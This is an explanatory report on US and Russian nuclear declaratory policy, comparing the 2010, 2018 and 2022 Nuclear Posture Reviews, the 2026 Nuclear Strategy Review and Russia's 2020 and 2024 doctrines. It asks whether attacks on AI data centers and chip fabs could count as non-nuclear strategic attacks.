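# Nuclear declaratory policy on non-nuclear strategic attacks and strikes on AI infrastructure

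## What is nuclear declaratory policy, and what does it do?

Nuclear declaratory policy is what a government says publicly about when it might use nuclear weapons. Of the nine states that have these weapons, all but Israel, which does not acknowledge its arsenal, have made such statements in a doctrine, white paper, defense review or speech. The United States has stated its policy mainly in the Nuclear Posture Review, a Pentagon study that every administration from Clinton's to Biden's carried out. Russia's president signs a short doctrine on nuclear deterrence, most recently in 2024. China restates its position in government white papers.

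The statements tend to be brief and cautious. The US Nuclear Posture Reviews of 2010, 2018 and 2022, each from a different administration, say in nearly the same words that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only "in extreme circumstances" to defend its vital interests or those of its allies and partners. None of the three limits those circumstances to nuclear attack. According to the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *Nuclear Declaratory Policy and Negative Security Assurances*, Russia reserves the option of using nuclear weapons against conventional aggression that creates a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity or to that of its ally Belarus. Such wording covers non-nuclear strategic attacks, meaning attacks without nuclear weapons whose effects are grave enough to threaten a state's vital interests. Whether destroying a country's AI data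 centers or chip factories could count as such an attack is a newer question.

### Declaration, guidance and decision

A declaration is only the public part of nuclear policy. The military plans from employment guidance, the mostly secret orders that tell it which nuclear options to prepare. In the United States, the president issues this guidance, the Pentagon turns it into more detailed instructions, and Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of US nuclear forces, writes the plans. The public sees an outline because the law requires the Pentagon to report to Congress on new guidance. The latest is the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024). Mount and Kristensen (2024), in *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump*, count the guidance behind it as the fourth revision since the end of the Cold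 War.

Planners working under that guidance prepare "deliberate" plans in advance against particular nuclear-armed adversaries. They must also be ready for "adaptive" planning, which means drawing up options during a crisis. Any plan for responding to a limited nuclear attack, or a grave non-nuclear one, must include a concept for managing escalation. American planners therefore work on responses to non-nuclear strategic attack, although it is unclear from the public summary whether those responses are nuclear. Targets and triggers are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether a plan exists for the loss of a power grid, let alone a data center.

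The third layer is the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the United States, only the president can order nuclear use. The 2024 guidance reaffirmed this, and Mount and Kristensen point out that Trump would therefore face no new constraints when he returned to office. Guidance requires officers to have options ready but does not require a president to choose one. A declaration is even less binding. A later president can drop it, and a sitting one could order a strike in a case it seems to exclude or decline to order one in a case it plainly covers. The nuclear threshold, the point at which a state would actually use nuclear weapons, may therefore be higher or lower than the one the state has declared.

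Declarations, guidance and decisions diverge partly because they serve different people. Diplomats and officials write a declaration in calm conditions for readers who include enemies, allies and voters. Guidance is for military planners, who need detail and have to consider the worst case. One person makes the decision, perhaps with little time and poor information, about an event that nobody described in advance.

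In 2026 the Pentagon gave an unusually clear example of reviewing employment guidance while keeping declaratory policy. In March Elbridge Colby, its policy chief, told senators that he planned no formal posture review and that the declaratory policy of Trump's first term was "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). In August he told Strategic Command's annual symposium that there was "nothing to improve on" in the existing language about extreme circumstances, according to the Department of War's transcript, *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby* (2026). He also confirmed there that his office was reviewing the employment guidance, and said the review was "not designed to be" public-facing.

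According to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026), that review will recommend more limited nuclear options, which probably means more types of tactical weapon (shorter in range and smaller in yield, for use on a battlefield). Colby argued that if the only options would bring a catastrophe out of all proportion to the stakes, political leaders would more likely refuse to use them. If he is right, the real American threshold in a regional war has been higher than the declared one, and the new options could lower it without any change to the declaration. But Admiral Richard Correll, who heads Strategic Command, said the purpose was to raise the threshold at which an adversary would consider nuclear use. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns against the new weapons, asks in *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026)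 whether Washington will come to depend on threats to start a nuclear war. Colby and Correll have given little indication of whether the added weapons are for striking first or for striking back.

At the same symposium, Colby said he feared a surprise mass attack less than a regional war in which one side might misread a military move as preparation for a total attack and respond on a far larger scale than anyone expected (Gulf News, *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war*, 2026). A leader who made that mistake could also use nuclear weapons in circumstances that no published text had mentioned.

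### Four kinds of statement

The strictest common declaration is *no first use*. *No-First Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a study by Chambers, Milne and colleagues that Congress required, describes it as a pledge not to use nuclear weapons except in response to an adversary's nuclear attack. China has the best-known example. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), from China's State Council Information Office, commits the government to no first use "at any time and under any circumstances". Taken at face value, this rules out a nuclear response to any conventional attack or cyberattack, however damaging.

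The Chinese government presents its no-first-use pledge as "the most practical measure of transparency", but American officials look at China's forces when judging whether to believe it. In the 2022 review, they warned that China's growing arsenal could let Beijing build limited first use into its strategy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). Inspecting the missiles would not settle the disagreement, because missiles that can be used to retaliate can also be used first.

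A *sole purpose* declaration states that nuclear weapons exist only to deter, or respond to, nuclear attack. Joe Biden gave a version of it as a candidate in 2020, when he wrote that the sole purpose of the US arsenal "should be deterring—and, if necessary, retaliating against—a nuclear attack" and promised to work to put that belief into practice. Sole purpose is close in practice to no first use, and governments usually accept or reject the two together. But no first use is a promise about conduct, while sole purpose describes what the weapons are for. A government that had declared a sole purpose could still claim, though the argument would be strained, that a nuclear strike on enemy missiles about to launch was consistent with it.

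*Negative security assurances* are promises not to use nuclear weapons against certain states that do not have them. The United States promised in its 2022 review, and again in its 2024 report, that it "will not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons" against non-nuclear states that belong to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) and comply with their obligations not to acquire such weapons. China gives its assurance to all non-nuclear states without conditions. On its plain wording, the American promise covers a non-nuclear state in good standing under the treaty even if that state attacks the United States by conventional means. It does not cover Russia, China or North Korea. Iran belongs to the treaty but is in dispute with Washington over compliance. The 2022 review added a separate policy for Iran, under which the United States would deter regional aggression with superior non-nuclear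 forces for as long as Iran had no nuclear weapon.

*Calculated ambiguity* is the practice of deliberately leaving unclear whether an attack would meet a nuclear response. For example, the 2022 review says that for states outside the negative assurance, there remains "a narrow range of contingencies" in which nuclear weapons may play a role in deterring attacks with strategic effect. It does not list the contingencies or define strategic effect, and the word "may" does not commit the United States to anything.

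### What a declaration is for

Governments choose among these formulas with several purposes in mind, one of which is to deter enemies. In 2022 the Biden administration rejected both no first use and sole purpose on this ground, finding an "unacceptable level of risk" in them given the non-nuclear capabilities that competitors were developing. The reasoning is that an attacker who knows exactly where a state's nuclear threshold lies can do a great deal of harm just short of it, while one who is unsure has to allow for the chance that a large cyberattack or missile strike will bring a nuclear reply. However, a vague threat is easier to disbelieve.

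Governments also want to reassure allies. The United States extends nuclear deterrence to more than 30 allies and partners, according to a Congressional Research Service paper summarized in Chomsky's *CRS report says U.S. extended nuclear deterrence faces new questions*. An ally with a large conventional army next door cares a good deal about whether the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend it before the other side has used any. The Arms Control Association's *Toward a Just U.S. Nuclear Declaratory Policy* notes that a declaration that nearly rules out nuclear use may lead allies, and opponents at home, to fear that adversaries will behave more aggressively. Ambiguity helps a government avoid that criticism, as well as the opposite criticism that it is too ready to use the weapons.

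A declaration can also discourage proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new states, in two ways that conflict. The first is to reassure allies, who have less need for their own bombs if they trust American protection; the Congressional Research Service gives this as part of the 2022 review's case for extended deterrence. The second is to avoid suggesting that nuclear weapons are useful against conventional, chemical or biological attacks. The broad threats that reassure allies suggest exactly that to other states. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) argues that calculated ambiguity sets an example for other states, and cites India, which in 2003 added an exception to its no-first-use policy for chemical or biological attacks. The political scientist Scott Sagan described India as "copying the United States". His interpretation of India's motives is hard to prove, but the two positions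 are similar.

Biden's record shows how these purposes conflict. He favored sole purpose as a candidate, but his administration's Nuclear Posture Review kept it only as a goal. The Arms Control Association's *New Nuclear Posture Review Sends Mixed Signals at Time of Heightened Nuclear Danger* called the result "broad and ambiguous" and a retreat from his pledge. Domestic politics also influences declaratory policy. After Trump lost the 2020 election, his administration released a public summary of its employment guidance that argued at length against sole purpose. Mount and Kristensen read the document as an attempt to constrain the incoming president.

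It is difficult to establish how much any of this wording affects an adversary, because when an attack doesn't happen, there is no record of what prevented it.

### AI infrastructure as a target

AI infrastructure means the data centers that train and run AI models, the factories, called fabs, that make their processors, and the power and networks they need. A frontier data center, one able to train the most capable models, holds tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized processors, linked to work on a single training run for weeks or months. It may draw hundreds of megawatts, as much as a city, and relies on substations, transformers and cooling equipment, much of which stands outdoors. A fab able to make leading AI processors costs well over ten billion dollars and takes years to build. Very few companies can run one, and the most important, TSMC, has most of its advanced capacity in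 Taiwan.

A rival might want to disable these sites to slow the other side's AI work, hurt its economy, or cripple military and intelligence services that run on the same machines. It might also fear that the other side is close to a decisive lead. Under the proposal known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which addresses this situation, rival states would deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project. An operator can shift some work from a damaged data center to other sites, but the destruction of a leading fab could hold up chip supplies for years, quite possibly including the attacker's.

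The means of attack matter as much as the target, and three need separating.

- **Cyber sabotage** uses code to corrupt a training run, destroy data, or damage equipment through the systems that control power and cooling. The standard precedent is Stuxnet, the malicious program that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant around 2010 and that no government has officially claimed.
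- **Covert physical sabotage** does its damage by hand or by hidden device, with the sponsor concealed: a fire at a substation, severed cables, tampered parts. The explosions that ruptured the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022 were of this type.
- **Open kinetic attack** is a strike with missiles, drones or bombs by forces whose origin is plain or soon becomes so.

The Department of Defense defines a strategic attack as a nuclear attack of any size or a significant non-nuclear attack "that has strategic-level effect", so a non-nuclear attack qualifies by its effect, whatever the weapon. The Congressional Research Service infers from the 2022 review that Chinese or Russian cyber, space or advanced conventional strikes might qualify, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *No-First-Use Policy Explained* says the 2018 wording on attacks against infrastructure could cover cyberattacks. By the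 Department's definition, malicious code that shut down much of a country's computing could qualify, while a missile strike on one server hall would not. The means would still matter to a leader deciding how to respond. An open kinetic attack kills people in public and has a known attacker, but after a covert fire or a corrupted training run, officials may spend months establishing who was responsible, or whether it was an attack at all.

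An attack on AI infrastructure therefore raises the separate questions of whether the attacked state's declared policy permits a nuclear response and whether its leader would order one. The first depends on what counts as a vital interest, a critical threat or a strategic effect under the policy's wording, and on whether the attacker has a negative security assurance. The second depends on the stakes, the available options, the certainty about who attacked, and the fear of what the other side would do next. The phrase "extreme circumstances" might be read to cover a ruined chip fab, but Colby, who would keep that phrase, expects leaders to refuse nuclear options whose consequences would be far worse than losing what they are fighting over.

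## What has the United States said about non-nuclear strategic attacks?

Every Nuclear Posture Review since 2010 has used the phrase "extreme circumstances," but the surrounding text has changed each time, and that text determines which non-nuclear attacks the United States threatens to answer with nuclear weapons. The 2018 review was the most explicit about this. The Biden administration replaced that wording in 2022, but it still matters because Trump's Pentagon has praised it.

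### 2010: a narrow range of contingencies

In its April 2010 review, the Obama administration called deterring nuclear attack the "fundamental role" of American nuclear weapons, which left room for lesser roles. It said there remained "a narrow range of contingencies" in which nuclear weapons might still help deter a conventional, chemical or biological attack by states not covered by the negative security assurance. The administration was therefore not ready to declare deterring nuclear attack the sole purpose of nuclear weapons, but it promised to work toward conditions that would allow it to do so.

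The drafters did not define "extreme" or "narrow", but they wanted nuclear weapons to play a smaller part in deterring non-nuclear attacks, as Reif (2018) points out in *Trump Seeks Expanded Nuclear Capabilities*. They did not cite cyberattacks, or attacks on nuclear command and control (the sensors, networks and procedures that warn, order and control nuclear forces), as grounds for a nuclear response.

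### The two sentences of 2018

The Trump administration released the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) on February 2 of that year. It kept the sentence about extreme circumstances and added two more. The first reads, "Extreme circumstances could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks." The second gives as examples attacks on the American, "allied, or partner civilian population or infrastructure", and attacks on American or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, or "warning and attack assessment capabilities".

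The phrase "could include" permits a nuclear response to a non-nuclear strategic attack without promising one. The document uses firmer wording for a terrorist nuclear attack on the United States or its allies and partners, which "would qualify" as an extreme circumstance.

The text gives no casualty figure, dollar value or other measure for "significant" or "strategic". Reif observes that the document contains no explicit definition, although it mentions chemical and biological weapons, large-scale conventional aggression and cyberattacks. The document refers to nuclear weapons' role in deterring non-nuclear attack more than 30 times.

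The phrase "include, but are not limited to" keeps the list open, so an adversary cannot infer that an attack on unlisted targets, such as undersea cables or financial networks, would be safe.

In the phrase "allied, or partner", allies are countries that have treaties with the United States, while "partner" has no fixed membership. It could plausibly cover Taiwan, which has had no defense treaty with Washington since 1980, or the Gulf states that host American bases. The second group omits partners and covers only American and allied nuclear forces.

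The "or" in "civilian population or infrastructure" means that an attack on infrastructure can count even if it kills few people. The text does not limit this to "critical" infrastructure or government-owned property. A privately owned factory or data center therefore fits the plain meaning of "infrastructure", although an attack on one would still have to be "significant" and "strategic" to count.

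**Nuclear forces, command and control, and warning.** The 2018 text lists these separately because of what they do. It says the American command system has to detect and characterize an attack, support planning, connect the people making the decision, receive the president's orders and direct the forces. The system relies on warning satellites and radars, communications satellites, aircraft and command posts. The Pentagon had last comprehensively updated it almost three decades earlier. An attack on a warning satellite might kill nobody and still leave a president unsure whether missiles were on their way. The harm in this group can therefore be military and invisible to the public, while the first group concerns damage to a society.

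Other passages of the 2018 review differ on how the United States would respond to a non-nuclear strategic attack. In listing what adversaries must understand, the review said that "we will defeat non-nuclear strategic attacks" and used the phrase "unacceptable consequences" only for nuclear escalation. Read alone, that suggests conventional forces would normally deal with the non-nuclear case. But the review also called for two new sea-based weapons, a low-yield warhead for submarine-launched ballistic missiles and a nuclear-armed cruise missile, and one stated benefit was a wider range of credible options for "responding to nuclear or non-nuclear strategic attack". It thus considered nuclear weapons that a president might find usable after a non-nuclear attack. The review stated that none of this lowered the nuclear threshold. It also said that a no-first-use policy was "not justified today"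 and that the United States would "retain some ambiguity" about what might lead to a nuclear response.

### From the leaked draft to the final text

On January 11, 2018, before the Department of Defense released its *Nuclear Posture Review*, the Huffington Post obtained a draft marked "pre-decisional". The argument over cyberattacks began with that draft, which the Pentagon changed little before releasing the final text.

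The declaratory sentences are almost the same in the draft and the final version. The final version changes "use" to "employment" in the sentence that limits when the United States would consider using nuclear weapons to extreme circumstances. Both versions include the two sentences about non-nuclear strategic attacks, with the same examples and open-ended list. The final version also repeats the extreme-circumstances sentence in its executive summary, which the draft does not, so people who read only the summary see the limit but not the examples that follow it in the main text.

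The revision that drew attention is in the section on Russia. The draft described options to deter Russian nuclear or non-nuclear strategic attacks, which "could now include" attacks on American nuclear command and control "in space and cyber space". The published version keeps the reference to attacks on command and control but drops the words about space and cyberspace. Defense News therefore overstated the change when it reported at the time that the Pentagon had eliminated the line and replaced it with a general statement about flexibility. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation specialist at the James Martin Center, describes the edit more accurately in *“WannaCry” About Trump’s Nuclear Posture Review?* as a deletion that obscured the meaning without changing it.

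His judgment is fair, because the published review still mentions cyber threats elsewhere. Defense News found that a passage on hedging against future threats, which lists "cyber" alongside chemical and biological attack and large-scale conventional aggression, appeared unchanged in the final version. Robert Soofer of the Pentagon's policy office and Greg Weaver of the Joint Staff, two of the review's main authors, told reporters that, to their knowledge, the leak had not led to any changes. Soofer added that he had never read the leaked draft, so his answer is weak evidence about why the words disappeared.

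### What the drafters said it meant

Officials described the new sentences as a clarification. At the Department of Defense's *News Briefing on the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), Patrick Shanahan, the deputy secretary of defense, said that the review "clarifies long-standing policy" and that this would lower the risk of nuclear use by anyone. Weaver told Defense News that the Obama policy had not ruled out anything as a potential extreme circumstance, and that the new text gave examples so that adversaries would not unwittingly cross the threshold.

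Officials gave answers that are harder to reconcile on whether a cyberattack could be such an example. General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters in late January that the document did not support the idea of a nuclear response "based on cyber". He said it repeated the 2010 position and "all we did is add one sentence". But when reporters asked Soofer whether a "debilitating" cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, he said yes, in the right context. He gave the example of an attack that caused thousands of American casualties in a city, and added, "We're not excluding it, no."

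At the official briefing, a reporter put the same question to John Rood, the Pentagon's policy chief at the time, saying that everyone was reading the text as a threat of nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks on infrastructure and asking whether that was the intended message. Rood neither confirmed nor denied it. He said it was easy to pick out one action in isolation, but the context of the attack would matter a great deal, including whatever else was happening on land, at sea or in the air. If a non-nuclear attack was strategic and had "substantial impacts to our infrastructure, to our people", he said, the government would weigh that context in choosing a response, "perhaps to include nuclear weapons".

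These answers are consistent if Selva meant that hacking alone would not justify nuclear use. Soofer and Rood were talking about effects, and on their account a cyberattack counts if it does what a devastating physical attack would do. But Soofer's example was mass death in a city, while Rood named infrastructure before people. Soofer's example gives little reason to expect a nuclear response to an attack that caused ruinous economic damage but few deaths, though Rood's answer leaves that possibility open. No official publicly settled the difference in 2018, which makes the text hard to apply to attacks on industrial sites.

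### Clarification or change?

Critics thought the new sentences did more than clarify. Lewis notes that the addition was two sentences long, contrary to what Selva said, and argues that it created a new category of non-nuclear events that might warrant a nuclear response. The 2010 drafters had not tried to define "extreme", and many observers had thought it unwise to be more precise. Lewis expects officials to keep adding to the category as they explain the text or speculate about new threats, until it includes "rather workaday scenarios that are not extreme at all". He concedes that Trump kept the extreme-circumstances formula and the promise to non-nuclear states, which Senator John McCain, among others, had criticized when Obama made it.

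Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official quoted by Reif, worried that the text raised the question of whether Washington might use nuclear weapons "more readily", or after attacks that were "less than fully catastrophic". James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment objected particularly to the threat of a nuclear response to attacks on command and control. He argued that a non-nuclear strike on American satellites would almost certainly cause no human casualties, so a nuclear reply would violate any notion of proportionality. Sixteen Democratic senators had already complained to Trump, based on the leaked draft, about new nuclear weapons and "widening their possible use".

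Foreign governments also reacted to the review but said little about these sentences. Japan praised its commitment to defending allies, and Germany's foreign minister criticized the new tactical weapons. Russia called the review anti-Russian, and China restated its no-first-use pledge.

Weaver is right that the 2018 review added no new cases in which policy allowed a nuclear response. The 2010 text left "extreme circumstances" undefined, so a president could already have answered a crippling cyberattack with nuclear weapons without contradicting it. But a declaration is also a signal, and the critics have the stronger argument about what the 2018 review signaled. It dropped the words "narrow range," added attacks on infrastructure and command systems, and warned that the list was incomplete. The government had said in 2010 that it wanted to rely less on nuclear weapons against non-nuclear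 attack, but in 2018 it listed such attacks as a reason to keep ambiguity and acquire more options. An adversary comparing the two documents would reasonably have concluded that the Pentagon now took the nuclear response to non-nuclear attack more seriously, even if the range of permitted cases had not grown.

### The promise to non-nuclear states and its reservation

The 2018 review also repeated Obama's negative security assurance to compliant non-nuclear members of the NPT. The assurance has no exception for severe attacks, so the review's examples of extreme circumstances would not apply to such a state even if it destroyed American infrastructure.

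The next sentence in the review limits how much such a state can rely on the promise. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reserved the right to make "any adjustment in the assurance" that might be warranted by the spread of non-nuclear strategic attack technologies and by American abilities to counter them. Lewis shows that a similar sentence in Obama's review concerned only the biological weapons threat. The 2018 drafters widened it to a whole class of technologies, which they did not list, though cyber weapons and long-range conventional missiles would be obvious candidates.

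Under this reservation, Washington may narrow the assurance as the technology spreads. An attack would not automatically cancel the assurance, but nothing in the wording requires notice of a change, so a government could announce one in the middle of a crisis. For a non-nuclear state considering a serious attack, the 2018 assurance was therefore worth somewhat less than the 2010 one.

### 2022: the narrow range returns

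The Biden administration published its review in October 2022, together with its National Defense Strategy. The review restored the sentence that the "fundamental role" of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack, and kept the one about extreme circumstances. It replaced the 2018 examples with a statement that American strategy must deter both nuclear attack and "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". The Blaze's *Pentagon changes postwar policy to allow nuclear strikes against non-nuclear threats* quotes that phrase, but its headline is wrong. The 2010 and 2018 reviews had also left open a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack, as had earlier administrations.

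The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review is narrower in tone than the 2018 review and omits its open-ended list and any mention of infrastructure. It is broader in one respect than the 2010 review, which referred to conventional, chemical and biological attacks. The phrase "strategic-level attacks" covers attacks by any means, so it could include a cyberattack or an attack in space with grave enough consequences. The 2022 review does not specify how narrow its "narrow range" of attacks is, and "high consequence" is no more precise than "significant" was in 2018.

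The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review rejected no first use and sole purpose, citing competitors' non-nuclear weapons and the particular vulnerability of some allies and partners to devastating non-nuclear attacks. A sole-purpose declaration would have withdrawn the nuclear threat against those attacks, so the administration was in effect saying that it wanted to keep the threat. It still retained the "goal of moving toward a sole purpose declaration", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, and promised to work with allies on steps that would make one possible.

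The 2022 drafters repeated the assurance to non-nuclear states and left out the reservation. The main differences among the three texts are as follows.

| | 2010 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterring nuclear attack | The "fundamental role" of the weapons | The highest priority, but "not the sole purpose" | The "fundamental role" of the weapons |
| Non-nuclear attacks covered | Conventional, chemical and biological | Attacks on population or infrastructure, or on nuclear forces, command and warning; the list is open | Strategic-level attacks of high consequence, with no list |
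| Limiting words | "Narrow range" | "Significant" | "Narrow range" |
| Reservation to the assurance for non-nuclear states | For the biological weapons threat | For all non-nuclear strategic attack technologies | None |
| Sole purpose | Not yet, but a goal | Rejected | Rejected for now, but a goal |

### The 2024 guidance and the 2026 defense strategy

The 2022 review informed the employment guidance that Biden's Pentagon summarized for Congress in November 2024. The summary did not restore the 2018 list, but it defined a strategic attack by its effect, which partly clarifies what the 2022 review meant by "strategic-level attacks." The United States did not further explain to adversaries which attacks it had in mind.

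The second Trump administration then published a National Defense Strategy on January 23, 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Pentagon drafts new nuclear strategy weighing tactical weapons against Russia, China*. It contains little on the subject. At the hearing recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive an Update on the National Defense Strategy* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, called it "nearly silent on the role of nuclear weapons" and said this was perhaps its most troubling flaw. CSIS's *Trump’s New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* highlights the strategy's commitment to modernize nuclear forces with attention to "deterrence and escalation management" and its vow never to leave the country vulnerable to nuclear blackmail. Neither passage specifies when the United States might use nuclear weapons or which non-nuclear attacks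 might lead it to do so.

At the same hearing, Colby told Senator Deb Fischer why he planned no formal posture review. He said the department had included the nuclear elements in the defense strategy at a high level, and the administration did not want to do things "just because we've done them". He said a deeper, classified review would address problems the department needed to solve. He thought most of the difficulties with the nuclear force were matters of execution and money.

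### The Nuclear Strategy Review of 2026

That deeper review became the Nuclear Strategy Review. Robert Kadlec, an assistant secretary of defense, testified that Colby's office and Strategic Command are conducting it (Arms Control Association, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*). He said it would examine the "two-peer problem", the need to deter Russia and China at once, and whether the weapons already on order were enough. In *Trump's Nuclear Review*, Edelman, Creedon and colleagues (2026) call it a "close hold mini review", too small to count as a formal posture review, but they expect it to have significant effects. Their group includes former officials, several of whom had recommended a review of this kind.

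The review concerns employment guidance, so it need not produce new declaratory language. In August Colby told the Strategic Command symposium that the review dealt with the responsibilities of that command's chief and the authorities of the defense secretary, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). He said he had "no announcement of any kind of change" in nuclear policy. On a call with reporters the same day, Correll stressed that declaratory policy had not changed.

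The Arms Control Association quotes Colby as seeking "rationally employable, limited options" that stand a chance of managing escalation favorably and avoiding "an inexorable spiral". He also wanted a strategy and forces tied to the American interest at stake, which in some regional cases would be "non-existential", a term in some tension with "extreme circumstances". The two are compatible, because a regional interest could be vital without being existential, but Colby was plainly thinking about nuclear use in wars that would not threaten the survival of the United States.

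NBC News reported that the review would also put less emphasis on damage limitation, the requirement to be able to destroy enough of an enemy's nuclear forces to reduce the harm they could do. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) welcomes this change because the requirement has led to larger arsenals and gives Russia and China a reason to launch early in a crisis. Some in Congress object to it, and one unnamed congressional staffer told NBC that it was hard to imagine a study more out of line with Trump's stated position on the nuclear deterrent.

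Most of this discussion concerns wars in which the other side might use tactical nuclear weapons first, so it applies less directly to non-nuclear strategic attacks. Correll described to reporters an "escalation maneuver" that runs from non-kinetic capabilities through conventional forces to a limited nuclear exchange and beyond. He said he wanted a president to have room to decide in "any conceivable escalation scenario". A president facing a devastating non-nuclear attack would have the same options. In 2018 the Pentagon said explicitly that low-yield weapons would widen the options for answering such an attack. Colby and Correll did not repeat that claim in their reported remarks, so attributing it to them would be an inference. But if the review adds limited nuclear options, they will make nuclear retaliation for a non-nuclear attack easier to carry out, whatever their purpose.

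Two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley, were still objecting to the plans on November 24, when they wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. They asked for a classified briefing on the review and for answers to their questions by December 15, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration’s tactical nuclear plans*. Common Dreams reports that they called tactical weapons "the gateway drug to nuclear destruction" and asked the Pentagon to keep a bright line between nuclear weapons and all others. The text of the review had not been made public by late November, so any conclusion about its contents rests on officials' statements and news reports. Those sources all point to new guidance on nuclear employment with no change in declaratory policy.

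### Which text is in force?

No later public document has replaced the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review as the formal statement of American declaratory policy. When Correll said in August 2026 that declaratory policy had not changed, he did not name another text. The 2022 "narrow range" wording is therefore still the formal policy, and the 2018 list of examples is no longer part of it.

In March, Colby praised the declaratory policy of Trump's first term, and Air & Space Forces Magazine took him to mean that the 2018 review was sufficient. He did not say that the administration had reinstated the 2018 wording or withdrawn Biden's 2022 wording. Both texts contain the sentence on extreme circumstances and leave room for a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack, so for most purposes the difference hardly matters. It does matter to a state that wants to know whether infrastructure is covered. The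 formal 2022 text does not mention infrastructure, but the officials who would advise the president admire the 2018 text, which does. The difference also matters to non-nuclear states, because only the 2018 assurance came with a reservation.

The goal of moving toward sole purpose is the part of the 2022 review least likely to survive in practice. Colby has said he prefers the first-term policy, which rejected sole purpose outright, and the options he wants would be useful mainly to a president prepared to consider limited nuclear war. The 2018 examples have not formally become policy again, so unless the administration publishes something new, they are best treated as a guide to how its officials understand "extreme circumstances".

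## What do Russia's 2020 and 2024 doctrines say about conventional attack?

Russia publishes a numbered list of the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons, something no US Nuclear Posture Review has included. Until 2020 the detailed policy was secret, and outsiders relied on brief passages in the Military Doctrine, a broader document issued in 2000, 2010 and 2014. On June 2, 2020, Vladimir Putin signed Decree No. 355, and Russia consolidated and released its nuclear deterrence policy for the first time (Bugos 2020, *Russia Releases Nuclear Deterrence Policy*). Sokov (2020), in *Russia Clarifies Its Nuclear Deterrence Policy*, found little new in it and thought it mainly clarified points that earlier doctrines had left vague.

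Putin replaced the 2020 decree on November 19, 2024, with Decree No. 991. His covering order, in MEMRI's translation, declares the 2020 decree "no longer in force", so the older text is now useful only for showing what changed. Both decrees have the same four parts: general provisions, the essence of nuclear deterrence, the conditions for moving to nuclear use, and the tasks of government bodies. The second part lists military dangers and the third lists conditions for nuclear use, and people often confuse the two lists.

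### The conditions side by side

The fullest English version of the 2020 text is *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020), an informal translation by CNA, an American research organization. The Russian Foreign Ministry published an official English version of the 2024 text, *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). The list is in paragraph 19 of each decree.

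| Condition | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | Reliable information that ballistic missiles have been launched at Russia or its allies | Unchanged |
| Weapons of mass destruction | An adversary uses nuclear or other such weapons on the territory of Russia or its allies | Adds their use against Russian forces or facilities abroad |
| Critical sites | An adversary acts on critically important state or military sites whose loss would disrupt the nuclear response | Unchanged in substance |
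| Conventional aggression | Aggression against Russia "when the very existence of the state is in jeopardy" | Aggression against Russia or Belarus that creates a "critical threat" to their sovereignty and/or territorial integrity |
| Massive air and space attack | Not listed | Reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross Russia's border |

All of these conditions permit nuclear use but do not require it. In the Foreign Ministry's wording, they "enable the possibility" of nuclear use, and both decrees leave the decision to the president.

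Russia's 2020 decree allowed a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks even when they did not threaten the state's existence, although most commentary focused on the phrase about that threat. The condition on ballistic missiles did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional warheads, which cannot be told apart in flight. A chemical or biological attack counted as a use of weapons of mass destruction, which was another of the decree's conditions. The clause on critical sites did not specify a type of weapon.

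Paragraph 17 of the 2020 doctrine and paragraph 18 of the 2024 doctrine reserve the right to use nuclear weapons in only two cases: after an attack with weapons of mass destruction, and after conventional aggression grave enough to meet the test in the table. Paragraph 19 of both doctrines then adds missile launches and attacks on critical sites. Neither doctrine explains whether each of these is enough alone or must also fit one of the two general cases. A cautious adversary would assume that each is enough.

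### From "very existence" to "critical threat"

The most important change is to the test for conventional aggression. A threat to a state's existence suggests invasion, the fall of the government or the destruction of most of the armed forces, whereas a threat to territorial integrity can concern one province. Because the 2024 doctrine joins sovereignty and territorial integrity with "and (or)", a critical threat to territory is sufficient even if the government in Moscow is secure. When Putin previewed the changes in September 2024, he spoke of a critical threat "to our sovereignty" (Liang and Mutalov, 2024, *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy*). The final decree added territorial integrity.

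*Russia's Updated Nuclear Doctrine Isn't a Blueprint for Weapons Use* (Grajewski, 2024) illustrates the difference with Ukraine's incursion into the Russian region of Kursk. The seizure of Kursk would not have met the 2020 doctrine's condition for nuclear use, because it would not come close to threatening Russia's existence, but it could meet the 2024 doctrine's condition.

The threshold then depends on what counts as a "critical" threat, and the decree does not say how to measure one, whether in square kilometers, casualties or economic damage. Савенко (2026), in *Россия расширила условия ядерной доктрины, почему это не привело к применению оружия*, an explainer on a Russian business site, reasonably argues that a border breach or damage to a military site does not by itself show how the leadership would rate the threat. The word "critical" does exclude some attacks, because a raid or a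 single missile strike violates territorial integrity without critically threatening it.

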